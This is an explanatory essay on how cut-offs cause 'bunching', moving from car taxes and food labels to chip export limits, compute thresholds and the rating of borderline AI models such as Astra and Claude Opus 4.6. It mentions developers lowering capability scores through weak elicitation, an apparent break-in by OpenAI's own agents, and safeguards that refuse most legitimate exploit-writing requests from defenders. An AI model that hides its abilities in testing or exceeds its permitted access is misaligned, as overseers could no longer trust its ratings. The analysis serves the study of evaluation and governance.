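A cereal maker whose recipe has 23 grams of sugar per 100 grams can turn a red British label amber by taking out half a gram. Taking out another ten grams would leave the label amber. Economists call a cut-off like this a notch, because a tiny change in the rated quantity brings a large change in consequences. The rating gives makers close to a notch a strong reason to cross it but no reason to go further, so their results pile up just on the favourable side and leave a gap on the other. This pattern is called bunching.

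### Who moves and who stays

Suppose each producer has a preferred value, x*, which it would choose if nobody rated the product. For a cereal, x* is the amount of sugar that gives the intended taste at the lowest cost. Products at or below the cut-off, c, get the better label. A producer whose x* is above c can stay there and accept a penalty k, such as a tax or lost sales, or move down to c at a cost of a(x* − c)², where a measures how hard the product is to change. Because the distance is squared, a change twice as large costs four times as much.

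A producer with x* above the cut-off c moves if a(x* − c)² is less than k, which means x* is below c + √(k/a). With c = 100, a = 1 and k = 25, the square root is 5, so every producer with x* less than 5 points above the cut-off moves.

| Preferred value | Cost of moving to 100 | Cost of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 25 | Moves |
| 104 | 16 | 25 | Moves |
| 106 | 36 | 25 | Stays |
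| 120 | 400 | 25 | Stays |

If ten producers prefer values in each one-point interval, the 50 between 100 and 105 all end up at 100, so a chart of the results has a spike of 50 at the cut-off and a gap up to 105. Producers above 105 or already below 100 change nothing.

The distance from which producers move grows with the square root of the penalty, so a penalty four times as large only doubles it, from 5 points to 10. Producers also differ in how easily they can change, so the gap is rarely empty in practice. If half of them had a = 25 instead of 1, that half would move only if they were within 1 point of the cut-off, and the stretch from 101 to 105 would keep half its producers.

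A charge for every point would spread the effort more evenly. Among the 250 producers who prefer values between 100 and 125, the notch leads 50 to cut their values by an average of 2.5 points. This lowers the combined total by 125 points and costs them about 417. A charge of 1 per point would lead all 250 to cut half a point each, achieving the same total reduction at a cost of only 62.5. The notch costs nearly seven times as much because 50 producers make the whole reduction through larger cuts.

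### A car tax and a rounded number

Fuel economy gives the clearest evidence, because regulators measure it to a tenth of a mile per gallon (mpg). Higher ratings are better, so results cluster just above the cut-off instead of just below it. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which Congress passed in 1978, rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 mpg and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4, so an extra 0.1 mpg saves $900.

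Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, examined 1,221 taxed models from 1991 to 2009, when the tax fell at every rating ending in .5. They found 150 models with ratings ending in .5 and 99 with ratings ending in .4. If the two endings were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about seven times in ten thousand. Allowing for the overall shape of the distribution barely changed the result.

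They also checked vehicles for which the tax gave makers no reason to aim for a cut-off. Passenger cars too efficient to owe the tax showed no clustering at .5, and neither did light trucks (pickups, vans and sport-utility vehicles), which Congress had exempted. Among taxed cars, the best-selling models were the most likely to be on the lower-tax side of a step. That makes sense if a redesign has a fixed cost, because a maker can spread that cost over more cars when a model sells well.

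The largest response was at 22.5 mpg, where the tax disappears. The shape of the distribution suggests that 57% of the cars within 1 mpg of that line should have been above it, but 82% were. Escaping the tax saved $1,000, and the two economists suspect that makers also wanted to avoid selling a car officially labelled a gas guzzler.

A policy change in Canada came close to an experiment. In March 2007 the government announced taxes and rebates that changed in steps with fuel economy. This surprised carmakers, who had already designed their 2007 models but could still adjust the 2008 ones. Of the 2007 models just short of a better step, 56 had a different fuel economy a year later. Twenty-six of these were now past the step by no more than 0.2 litres per 100 kilometres, and only three were short of it by that margin.

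Bunching also occurs when no tax or payment depends on the result. US window stickers give city and highway fuel economy as whole numbers, so a car that gets 29.49 mpg has 29 on its sticker and one that gets 29.50 has 30. Sallee and Slemrod call this a presentation notch because crossing the line changes only what buyers see. Of the city figures closest to a rounding line, 742 out of 1,382 (54%) were on the upper side, as were 791 out of 1,424 highway figures (56%). These shares are smaller than the 60% at the tax steps, but with so many cars they are very unlikely to be due to chance. A three-colour label can therefore produce bunching even with no rule attached, provided that customers look at it.

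Sallee and Slemrod estimated whether the adjustments benefited society. They assumed that an extra mile per gallon was worth $800 to society, about the average rate of the tax. A smooth tax would then reward every tenth of a mile per gallon with $80. The stepped tax gives nothing for most tenths and $800 for one that crosses a cut-off, so a carmaker could rationally spend $799 on a change worth $80 to everyone else. They estimated that the last-minute changes left society $10.50 worse off per car, while a smooth tax would have left it $2.70 better off. The estimate covers only late adjustments to nearly finished cars, not any larger design decisions that the tax encouraged.

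### Warning labels on food

Chile's Food Act of 2016 requires a warning label on packaged food with too much sugar, salt, saturated fat or energy. In the law's first stage, the limits per 100 grams of solid food were 22.5 grams of sugar, the figure at which British labels turn red, and 350 kilocalories. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied 94 breakfast cereals, using sales at Walmart's Chilean stores and nutrition tables from before and after the law. They also asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels then, to guess how much sugar and energy each cereal contained.

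In 2016, 27 cereals were over the sugar cut-off. By 2018, nine of them had dropped below it, six of those to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Of the 55 cereals over the calorie cut-off, 13 got under it, and eight of those stopped right at it. Average sugar content and calories, weighted by sales before the law, fell by 11.5% and 2.8%.

The penalty for staying above a line was lost sales, and its size depended on what shoppers already believed. Sales of labelled cereals fell by about a quarter relative to unlabelled ones. For labelled cereals that people had wrongly thought were low in calories, the fall was 40% and lasted. For those that people already knew were fattening, sales dipped but recovered within six months. In the calculation above, k was large only when shoppers learned something new from the label.

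The cost of changing the product mattered as much. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, found that makers reformulated virtually every yoghurt that was over the cut-off, but only 5% of the cookies. A yoghurt maker can swap sugar for a cheap sweetener, but sugar also gives a cookie bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. When Chile later tightened its cut-offs, makers in the easy categories reformulated again, and their products bunched at the new cut-offs. Across all the food that regular Walmart customers bought, sugar per dollar spent fell by 9% and calories by 6%, partly because makers changed recipes and partly because shoppers chose differently.

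Israel's food labels allow a better test, because some firms sell so little there that they had little reason to respond. The government enacted the policy in December 2017, introduced the labels in January 2020 and tightened the cut-offs a year later. *Strategic Adaptation to Future Demand Shifts* (Avishay-Rizi and Reshef, 2025) compares Israeli producers with foreign ones, using photographs of food packages that research assistants took in supermarkets over more than three years. Osem, a local company, makes 85% of its ketchup sales in Israel, and it brought out a low-sodium version before the labels arrived. Heinz, which makes less than 0.5% of its ketchup sales there, kept its recipe.

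Of the products due to get a label, Israeli firms had brought 137 out of 1,007 below at least one cut-off by 2020, while foreign firms had done so with 7 out of 554. Nearly all the changes were to products just over a cut-off, as the calculation predicts. Israeli firms were no more likely than foreign ones to make changes that did not remove a label, and a general taste for healthier food does not easily explain this.

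A spike next to a cut-off can be older than the cut-off. Before the law, many Israeli products already had exactly 500 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams, because recipes tend towards round numbers, and the government then chose 500 as its first cut-off. Without the figures from 2019, a spike at 500 in 2020 would have been little evidence that the law had caused it.

Israeli firms were also good at guessing which products' sales a label would reduce. Sales of products with at least one label fell by 16% relative to unlabelled ones. A sugar warning cut sales of yoghurt but had no effect on sales of chocolate and cookies. Firms had concentrated on the vulnerable categories before they had any sales figures, and larger firms did this better than smaller ones.

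### Four ways to get a better label

A producer near a cut-off can respond in ways that lead to similar ratings but have very different effects on the risk. The regulator hopes for a real improvement, such as less sugar in a cereal or smoother panels under a car to cut air resistance.

Another response is to improve the score without reducing the danger. Sallee and Slemrod describe a feature in some manual cars that forces the driver to shift from first gear straight into fourth at certain speeds. Most enthusiasts believe that carmakers install it to reduce the Gas Guzzler Tax, and shops sell kits advertised as disabling it. A car fitted with such a kit keeps its rating but burns more fuel than the rating implies.

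Producers can also shift the harm to something nobody rates. Japan's fuel-economy targets become easier in steps as cars get heavier, so a carmaker close to a step can meet the rule by adding weight. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimate that carmakers responded by adding an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of Japanese cars. The extra weight increases fuel use, which the rule was meant to reduce, and makes the cars more dangerous to anyone they hit. Ito and Sallee put the cost at around $1 billion a year.

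When the Gas Guzzler Tax began to affect cars getting about 20 mpg in 1985, those cars abruptly lost market share to untaxed light trucks with the same fuel economy. In Chile, manufacturers that cut sugar from their cereals often added sweeteners. Of the 17 reformulated cereals whose ingredients Barahona and colleagues could compare, nearly half had newly added maltitol and about a third stevia. Whether this shifted harm elsewhere depends on how the sweeteners affect people, which the labels don't cover.

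Finally, a producer can split a product or withhold it. Ito and Sallee cite research on American livestock farms that stayed small to avoid federal rules that apply above a certain size. An assessor who lists one ship fire as two smaller fires gets the same advantage, though the actual risk is unchanged. Withholding products leaves a gap above the line but no spike below it. In Israel, firms showed no clear sign of withdrawing products to avoid a label, although new products were less likely than existing ones to be over the sugar and sodium lines.

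### When bunching does good

Bunching accounted for a large part of the labels' benefit in Chile, even though it sounds like cheating. Barahona and colleagues estimated that benefit with a model of the cereal market. With recipes and prices fixed, the labels were worth $0.27 a year to the average customer. When firms could change both, the gain rose 70%, to $0.46. These sums are small because the average customer spends only about $25 a year on cereal.

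The 70% comes from a model whose assumptions favour reformulation, namely that the new recipes taste the same and the sweeteners are harmless. The first is reasonable, since makers run blind taste tests. Even with these assumptions, the gain came from calories. For sugar alone the model gave a loss, because cereals that had lost their warning still had nearly 22.5 grams of sugar, and shoppers took the missing label to mean the cereal was low in sugar. The researchers assumed that shoppers did not know about the bunching.

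Their model can also help choose a cut-off. If recipes never changed, the best cut-off for sugar would be 16.5 grams, where the label is most informative to shoppers. Once firms respond, it would be 8.5 grams, because a stricter cut-off leads them to remove more sugar.

The Chilean result carries over to AI only if developers get below a capability threshold by making their models less able to do harm. For example, a developer could leave detailed papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data. This would be comparable to reducing the sugar in a food if the model also failed under determined testing and nobody could easily restore the ability with further training. The last condition is hard to meet when anyone can download the weights. The model must also be worse at the dangerous task itself, because a model that is worse only at the test questions gets a better rating without being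 less dangerous.

Bunching below a threshold does more harm with AI models than with food labels. When a cereal scores above the line, its maker loses sales, which protects people only through the choices shoppers make. When a model scores above a capability threshold, its developer has to pay for safeguards, which reduce harm directly. Suppose that harm is proportional to a model's score and that safeguards prevent nine-tenths of it. A model that scores 102 and has safeguards then does about a tenth of the harm of one that scores 100 and has none. A developer that lowered the score by two points to avoid the safeguards would leave everyone else much worse off, even though the model really would be slightly less capable.

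### Chips that fit under export limits

One clear case of designing to a cut-off in AI involves chips rather than models. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that met two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, which Nvidia's A100 reached. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with the rate cut to 400. It later made the H800 from its faster H100 in the same way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

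A year later the department dropped the data-exchange test and tightened the others, so the controls covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20. It scored 2,368 for total processing performance, a measure of speed that allows for the precision of the arithmetic, just below the 2,400 that would have brought it under the controls. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and the rules at the time did not limit memory speed. Fast memory is especially useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 too, taking memory speed into account.

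From Washington's point of view, these chips were partly a real improvement, since an H20 is much slower at training than an H100. Their memory speed, which the rules didn't limit, was closer to the extra weight on Japanese cars.

The latest rules deal with a different way round the limits. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad* (2026), a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one in another country, and American officials moved to close this gap in 2026. Meanwhile, some stronger chips were going to China openly. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes an arrangement that sent Nvidia's H200 through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff.

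The US government issued further rules on 16 November 2026, and Nvidia said the next day that it would stop selling the H200 in China. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the latest quarter. The new rules restrict China's access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) expect them to slow the development of Chinese models, in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. Chip design for this market has continued, however. Liu reports in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* that Nvidia plans small shipments of a chip tailored for Chinese customers, some of whom had already ordered it.

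You can see without statistics that a company is designing chips to fall just below a cut-off when it makes so few models and publishes their specifications. Regulators could see it too, and each time they moved the cut-off or added a new one.

### The EU's line for training compute

The EU's AI Act treats the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of danger. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had extra duties, including testing them for serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting them against theft.

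A developer that plans to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could cut its training run by a little over 9% and avoid the extra duties that apply above 10²⁵. The model might be slightly worse, but it would also be cheaper to train. A leading company that plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ would have to cut 97%, which would ruin the model, so it will accept the duties. Any bunching just below the line should therefore come from smaller developers, and a rule that people discuss as one for the largest companies would mostly change the behaviour of those just behind them.

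A developer can also stay under the compute cut-off without giving up capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, training methods and model designs can all make a model more capable without more computation. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or let a model use more computation for each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that techniques that save training compute could let developers raise capabilities while avoiding extra regulation. Developers also have some room in how they measure compute, because people disagree about how to count operations for different kinds of system.

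The EU foresaw some of this. The European Commission can decide that a model below the line has high-impact capabilities anyway, and it can change the line as technology improves. Staying just under the line is therefore less safe for a developer than it would be under a purely numerical rule.

It is unknown whether developers stop just short of 10²⁵. The prediction that they will rests on incentives, and public data could hardly confirm it. Most well-known commercial models have no published compute figure, according to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), so outsiders rely on estimates such as 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. If such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, a cluster of models just below 10²⁵ would appear spread out between about half and twice that figure.

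There are also few models to study. About 30 public models were above the 10²⁵ line in April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), whereas Sallee and Slemrod had 249 cars within a tenth of a mile per gallon of a step. Even if models did cluster just below 10²⁵, we would have to rule out an innocent explanation, because developers want to save computation whether or not there is a law. A before-and-after comparison like the one in Israel would help, but only with real compute figures.

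### Weak tests

The easiest way to get a model under a capability threshold is to test it badly. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training on the task. Weak elicitation lowers the score without making the model less dangerous. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 5% of its attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will usually record a failure. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker can try 20 times, so the one-attempt test is a poor measure of the danger.

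Lowering a model's real ability is expensive, but lowering its score by testing less costs nothing and even saves money, so a is close to zero. As a shrinks, √(k/a) grows without limit, so a model far above the threshold can end up below it just as easily as one slightly above it. There is also no reason for the score to stop just below the threshold. Weak testing might therefore leave no spike or gap, so a smooth spread of scores would not show that developers were testing properly.

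Results can cluster just below a cut-off even when testers are honest, because a company under pressure to release a model may stop testing when the results look reassuring. Separately, raters can nudge a borderline score over a line. Outsiders have trouble checking because they often cannot audit or compare companies' thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that a company can therefore justify the speed of its releases while claiming safety commitments similar to its competitors'.

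There is some evidence that developers do not always keep their results just below a cut-off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra fit the same pattern.

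The penalty for crossing a cut-off may be smaller than it looks, since the Critical rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. A high rating may even be good advertising. Sallee and Slemrod noticed that the most expensive sports cars did not bunch on the cheaper side of the tax steps, and suggested that their buyers might see poor mileage as a sign of power. A developer selling the world's best hacking model to security companies might also welcome a Critical label. That would weaken the incentive to bunch, but only for dangerous capabilities that customers want, such as hacking, and not for ones like helping to make a biological weapon.

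Researchers have observed bunching among cars and foods, and chips have clearly been designed to fit a line. For AI models, bunching at capability thresholds or compute lines remains a prediction, and there seems to be no published measurement of it. Detecting weak elicitation would need a different kind of test. Independent testers could repeat developers' evaluations with as much effort as a serious attacker would make, then compare the two sets of scores across many models. If developers test less hard when a threshold is close, the scores should differ most for models that the developer placed just below a threshold.

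## Borderline models and the pressure on those who rate them

Some developers try to stay just under a cut-off, but even those that don't will sometimes build a model that falls close to one. Someone then has to decide which rating it gets, and that person usually works for the company that wants to release the model.

A model can be borderline for three reasons. The measurement may be noisy, so the same test on another day would give a different score. The threshold may be vaguely worded, so people who agree about what the model did still disagree about whether it qualifies. Or the evidence may be indirect, because testers measured something easier and safer to test than the danger itself, such as the model's answers to questions about laboratory work. Each problem needs a different remedy. A longer test reduces noise, but it won't settle how many computer systems count as "many", and a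 thousand good answers about laboratory work don't show that a novice who read them could grow a virus.

### Noise at the line

The usual measure of noise is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between a score and the model's average over endless repeats of the test. A model that gets 62% right on 150 independent questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points (√(0.62 × 0.38 / 150)).

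Suppose a model's true ability is half a standard error above the line, or 2 points on a test like that one. If the errors follow a normal curve, it will score below the line 31% of the time. Now suppose the testers accept a green result at once but treat a red one as a possible fault in the set-up and rerun the test, up to three tries in all. The chance of at least one green is then 1 − 0.69³, or 67%, even though the model belongs in red. Nobody has falsified anything, and each rerun may have been reasonable.

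This model gets green 19% of the time if testers average the three scores, and 3% if they take the highest. Taking the highest suits a dangerous task that an attacker can attempt repeatedly, but it would also give red 67% of the time to a model half a standard error too weak to count as dangerous. These figures assume independent runs. If the testers reuse the same 150 questions, the part of the error that comes from the choice of questions is the same in every run, so reruns help a borderline model less.

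The line can also be noisy. OpenAI sets the line for several of its biology tests at the 80th percentile of expert scores. For a test on finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, the company had scores from only 12 scientists, so the line depended heavily on the third-best score. A different 12 scientists could easily have moved it by a few points.

### Which mistake costs more

A rater who knows how noisy a score is can use that to decide how to rate a borderline model. Suppose the score is 62, the standard error is 4 and the line is 65. The score is 0.75 standard errors below the line, so there is about a 23% chance that the model's true ability is above it. This assumes a flat prior, meaning that before the test the rater thought every level of ability equally likely.

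Whether 23% is too high depends on how bad each mistake is. A false green leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, while a false red puts expensive safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. If a false green counts as a loss of 9 and a false red as a loss of 1, and p is the chance that the model is over the line, then green has an expected loss of 9p and red has an expected loss of 1 − p. Red is the better choice whenever p is above 10%.

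| Score | Chance of being over 65 | Expected cost of green | Expected cost of red | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 4% | 0.36 | 0.96 | Green |
| 60 | 11% | 0.95 | 0.89 | Red, just |
| 62 | 23% | 2.04 | 0.77 | Red |
| 65 | 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 | Red |

The working line has therefore fallen from 65 to about 60, so a developer now has the same reason to prefer 59 to 61 as it once had to prefer 64 to 66. Red now covers both models that are probably dangerous and models that nobody has shown to be safe, and someone who sees only the colour can't tell which is which. A model that scores 61 gets red even though there is an 84% chance that it is under the official line.

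One effect of the rule is welcome. With a standard error of 2 the working line would be 62.4, and with a standard error of 8 it would be 54.7, so a developer that measures more carefully gets more room. (So does one that understates its standard error, which is a reason to ask how it arrived at the figure.)

The flat prior is somewhat questionable. If the rater expected a model of this generation to be around 50, with a standard deviation of 8, the same score of 62 would leave only a 7% chance that it was over the line, and the model would get green. A rater who expected around 70 would put the chance at 35%. Two careful raters can therefore give the same score opposite colours, both with defensible arithmetic.

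The threshold also depends on the cost of the safeguards. If that cost tripled while the danger stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%, and the model with a 23% chance would turn from red to green without any change in the model. That is legitimate if the costs fall on society, but less reassuring when the company that would pay for the safeguards also estimates p.

### Inspectors and teachers in New York

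Evidence from New York suggests that raters near a line lean towards the better label, including raters who gain nothing obvious by it. Since 2010 the city's restaurant inspectors have given points for violations, and the total determines a letter grade that the restaurant displays to customers. Up to 13 points earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and anything higher a C. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, analysed more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), focusing on New York and San Diego. In New York, many inspections ended with a score of 13 and few with 14.

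Unlike a carmaker, who can adjust a design until it clears a line, a restaurant owner can hardly aim for exactly 13 points, because the owner doesn't know which faults the inspector will notice. The inspector knows the running total and has some discretion over how many points a fault deserves, so the pile-up suggests that inspectors are influencing the totals. Appeals may also contribute, since restaurants could contest their scores before a tribunal, and successful appeals would push totals the same way.

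Ho also found that a restaurant's score on one inspection poorly predicted its score on the next, which suggests that many restaurants on either side of the cutoff were similar. A restaurant that missed an A on its first inspection got a second one before the city graded it. Ho concluded that the scheme shifted inspectors' time from the most hazardous kitchens to settling grades. In San Diego, where grading was much older, nearly every restaurant had an A.

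The evidence from schools is stronger because the rules changed partway through. New York State's Regents exams are high-school exit exams marked out of 100, and a student generally needs 65 to pass. For years teachers marked their own school's papers, and schools re-marked those that scored between 60 and 64 but not those that had just passed. As with the reruns above, this moves borderline papers above the pass mark even if every marker is honest.

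In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), the economists Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff used scores well away from the cut-offs to estimate how scores would have been distributed without inflation, and compared this with the actual distribution. They estimated that about 40% of the scores that would have landed just below a cut-off in the core subjects between 2004 and 2010 were inflated, or about 6% of all the exam papers. Most of the inflation disappeared when the state ended the second marking in 2011, and the rest disappeared after New York City stopped teachers from marking their own school's papers.

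The economists found little sign that pressure on schools to hit targets, or bonuses, explained the pattern. The teachers seem to have wanted to help students they knew. Some students did benefit, since an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points, probably because some stronger students moved on without having learned the basics.

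Nobody could run this analysis on AI models. The Regents study had many exam papers from before and after a reform to compare, while only a handful of AI models have been close calls, and no one knows their true positions relative to the threshold. The evidence on AI raters consists of a few decisions whose reasoning the companies published.

### Biology tests that models pass too easily

When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety policy, it wrote that its capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not say with confidence whether they had passed it. It described its biological ratings as being in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong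 evidence that the risk is high either.

Evidence about borderline models is mostly indirect, because direct evidence is slow to gather. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends the company has a more powerful model than the one tested. Where it was unsure, Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as it had with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and it describes the cost as reasonable. Most of the work on the safeguards went into classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers.

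Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to adopt safeguards too. "We can't rule it out" was a good enough reason for Anthropic to act on its own, but a weak argument for persuading others. A red rating that means "not shown to be safe" persuades fewer people than one that means "dangerous".

Precautions also become more burdensome further up the scale. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, cited by Anthropic, the highest standard of protection for a model's weights is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. At that level a false red could mean stopping work altogether, so a company would need a much higher p before it chose red.

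OpenAI faced the same difficulty with Astra. Safety training makes the model decline many questions on the four tests that bear on whether it could help a novice make a known biological threat, and a refusal doesn't show that it lacks the answer. OpenAI published both the plain scores and a set that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Line (%) | Plain score (%) | Counting refusals as successes (%) |
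|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests if refusals count as successes, and on two if they don't. On the multiple-choice test, which has only 60 questions, counting refusals as successes raised the score by almost 27 points, far more than noise would. OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between current models. It decided that Astra should "precautionarily be treated as High" and added that laboratory studies might later change this conclusion. The decision required little change because earlier models already had the High safeguards.

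### A survey of sixteen colleagues

Claude Opus 4.6 was harder for Anthropic to rate. Its *System Card* (February 2026) describes it as having strong abilities in software engineering and long agentic tasks. One of the thresholds in force at the time concerned AI research. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic had automated tests for this, but Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of them. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary, reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task with an experimental set-up. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Because the tests could no longer rule anything out, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

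The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

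The evaluator METR examined this reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), with access to unpublished material. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to people whose answers implied more risk, which repeats the pattern of marking near-failures a second time. METR saw no sign that these messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of them. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that its purpose was to rule the next safety level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

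METR's most damaging criticism is that the survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would tick the same box. Under the nine-to-one rule above, a rater needs to know whether the chance is below 10%, and this survey could not have shown that, however employees answered. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

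The threshold's wording was also a problem. METR pointed out that a model could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Such a model would not fully automate a researcher's job, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously, which was the danger the threshold was meant to catch.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own measurements of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of a scientific field being automated. METR said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. The green rating was therefore probably right, but the process behind it was poor. Zvi Mowshowitz took much the same view when the model was released, and doubted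 that the process would get the next big model right. The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in comments that Mowshowitz collected, also did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but objected to "Anthropic marking their own homework" and to the potential for groupthink and social pressure.

GovAI explains that under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive to rate a model green rather than declare that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy, and it replaced the AI research threshold in the same month.

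Anthropic had already found a partial way out. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it recalls committing to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard that the AI research threshold would have required. It did so "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do. If the company does the extra work whichever side of the line the model is on, a close call matters less and there is less to gain from tilting it. Anthropic had to write a long report that it might not have owed, but outsiders learned more than a rating would have told them, including the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

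The decision stayed with Anthropic throughout. METR's review came afterwards, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it made no redactions.

### Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI, by contrast, labelled Astra "cannot rule out" for cybersecurity on 7 August and rated it Critical on 1 September. The 25 days in between show the burden on a company that acts on a borderline label.

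Many of the Astra projects that OpenAI had paused were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold by then. Its automatic monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. The company would have faced some of these delays and monitoring demands anyway because of the Hugging Face break-in. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

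The move from "cannot rule out" to Critical was therefore smaller than it looked, because OpenAI had already been treating the uncertain model internally almost as if it were Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, had written in August that he was proud it was "erring on the side of caution".

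Most of the remaining doubt concerned the wording of the Critical rating. One route to it requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The OpenAI system card contains evidence both for and against Astra meeting this standard. In the browser test, the company's experts gave Astra no ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some protections that real users have. They told the model to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

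Irregular, the outside testing company, got different results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model solved 34. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many", and Irregular's results leave room to argue about "hardened". A company that wanted to rate Astra High could have made a respectable case from these facts.

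Some of the automated scores were weak evidence as well. Astra got 100% on a public benchmark in which models must turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws.

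Unlike the New York teachers, OpenAI chose the less convenient rating when in doubt. It would be rash to read much into that, because the rating didn't prevent a release and brought some prestige. It also came just after a real break-in by the company's own agents, when a lenient rating would have been hard to defend. The company's leadership makes the decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and under the OpenAI framework a board committee oversees it. Outside testers supplied evidence but had no vote.

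OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also disrupt users' work by mistaking it for an attack, even when the task had nothing to do with security, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). People using ChatGPT might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

Security staff without special access lost the most. Defenders often need to write a small working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such requests with the normal safeguards and 92% for approved users of a programme called Daybreak Blue. The Critical label accounts for little of that gap, because OpenAI's previous model, rated only High, completed 5% for ordinary users and 90% for approved ones.

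### Models that recognise tests

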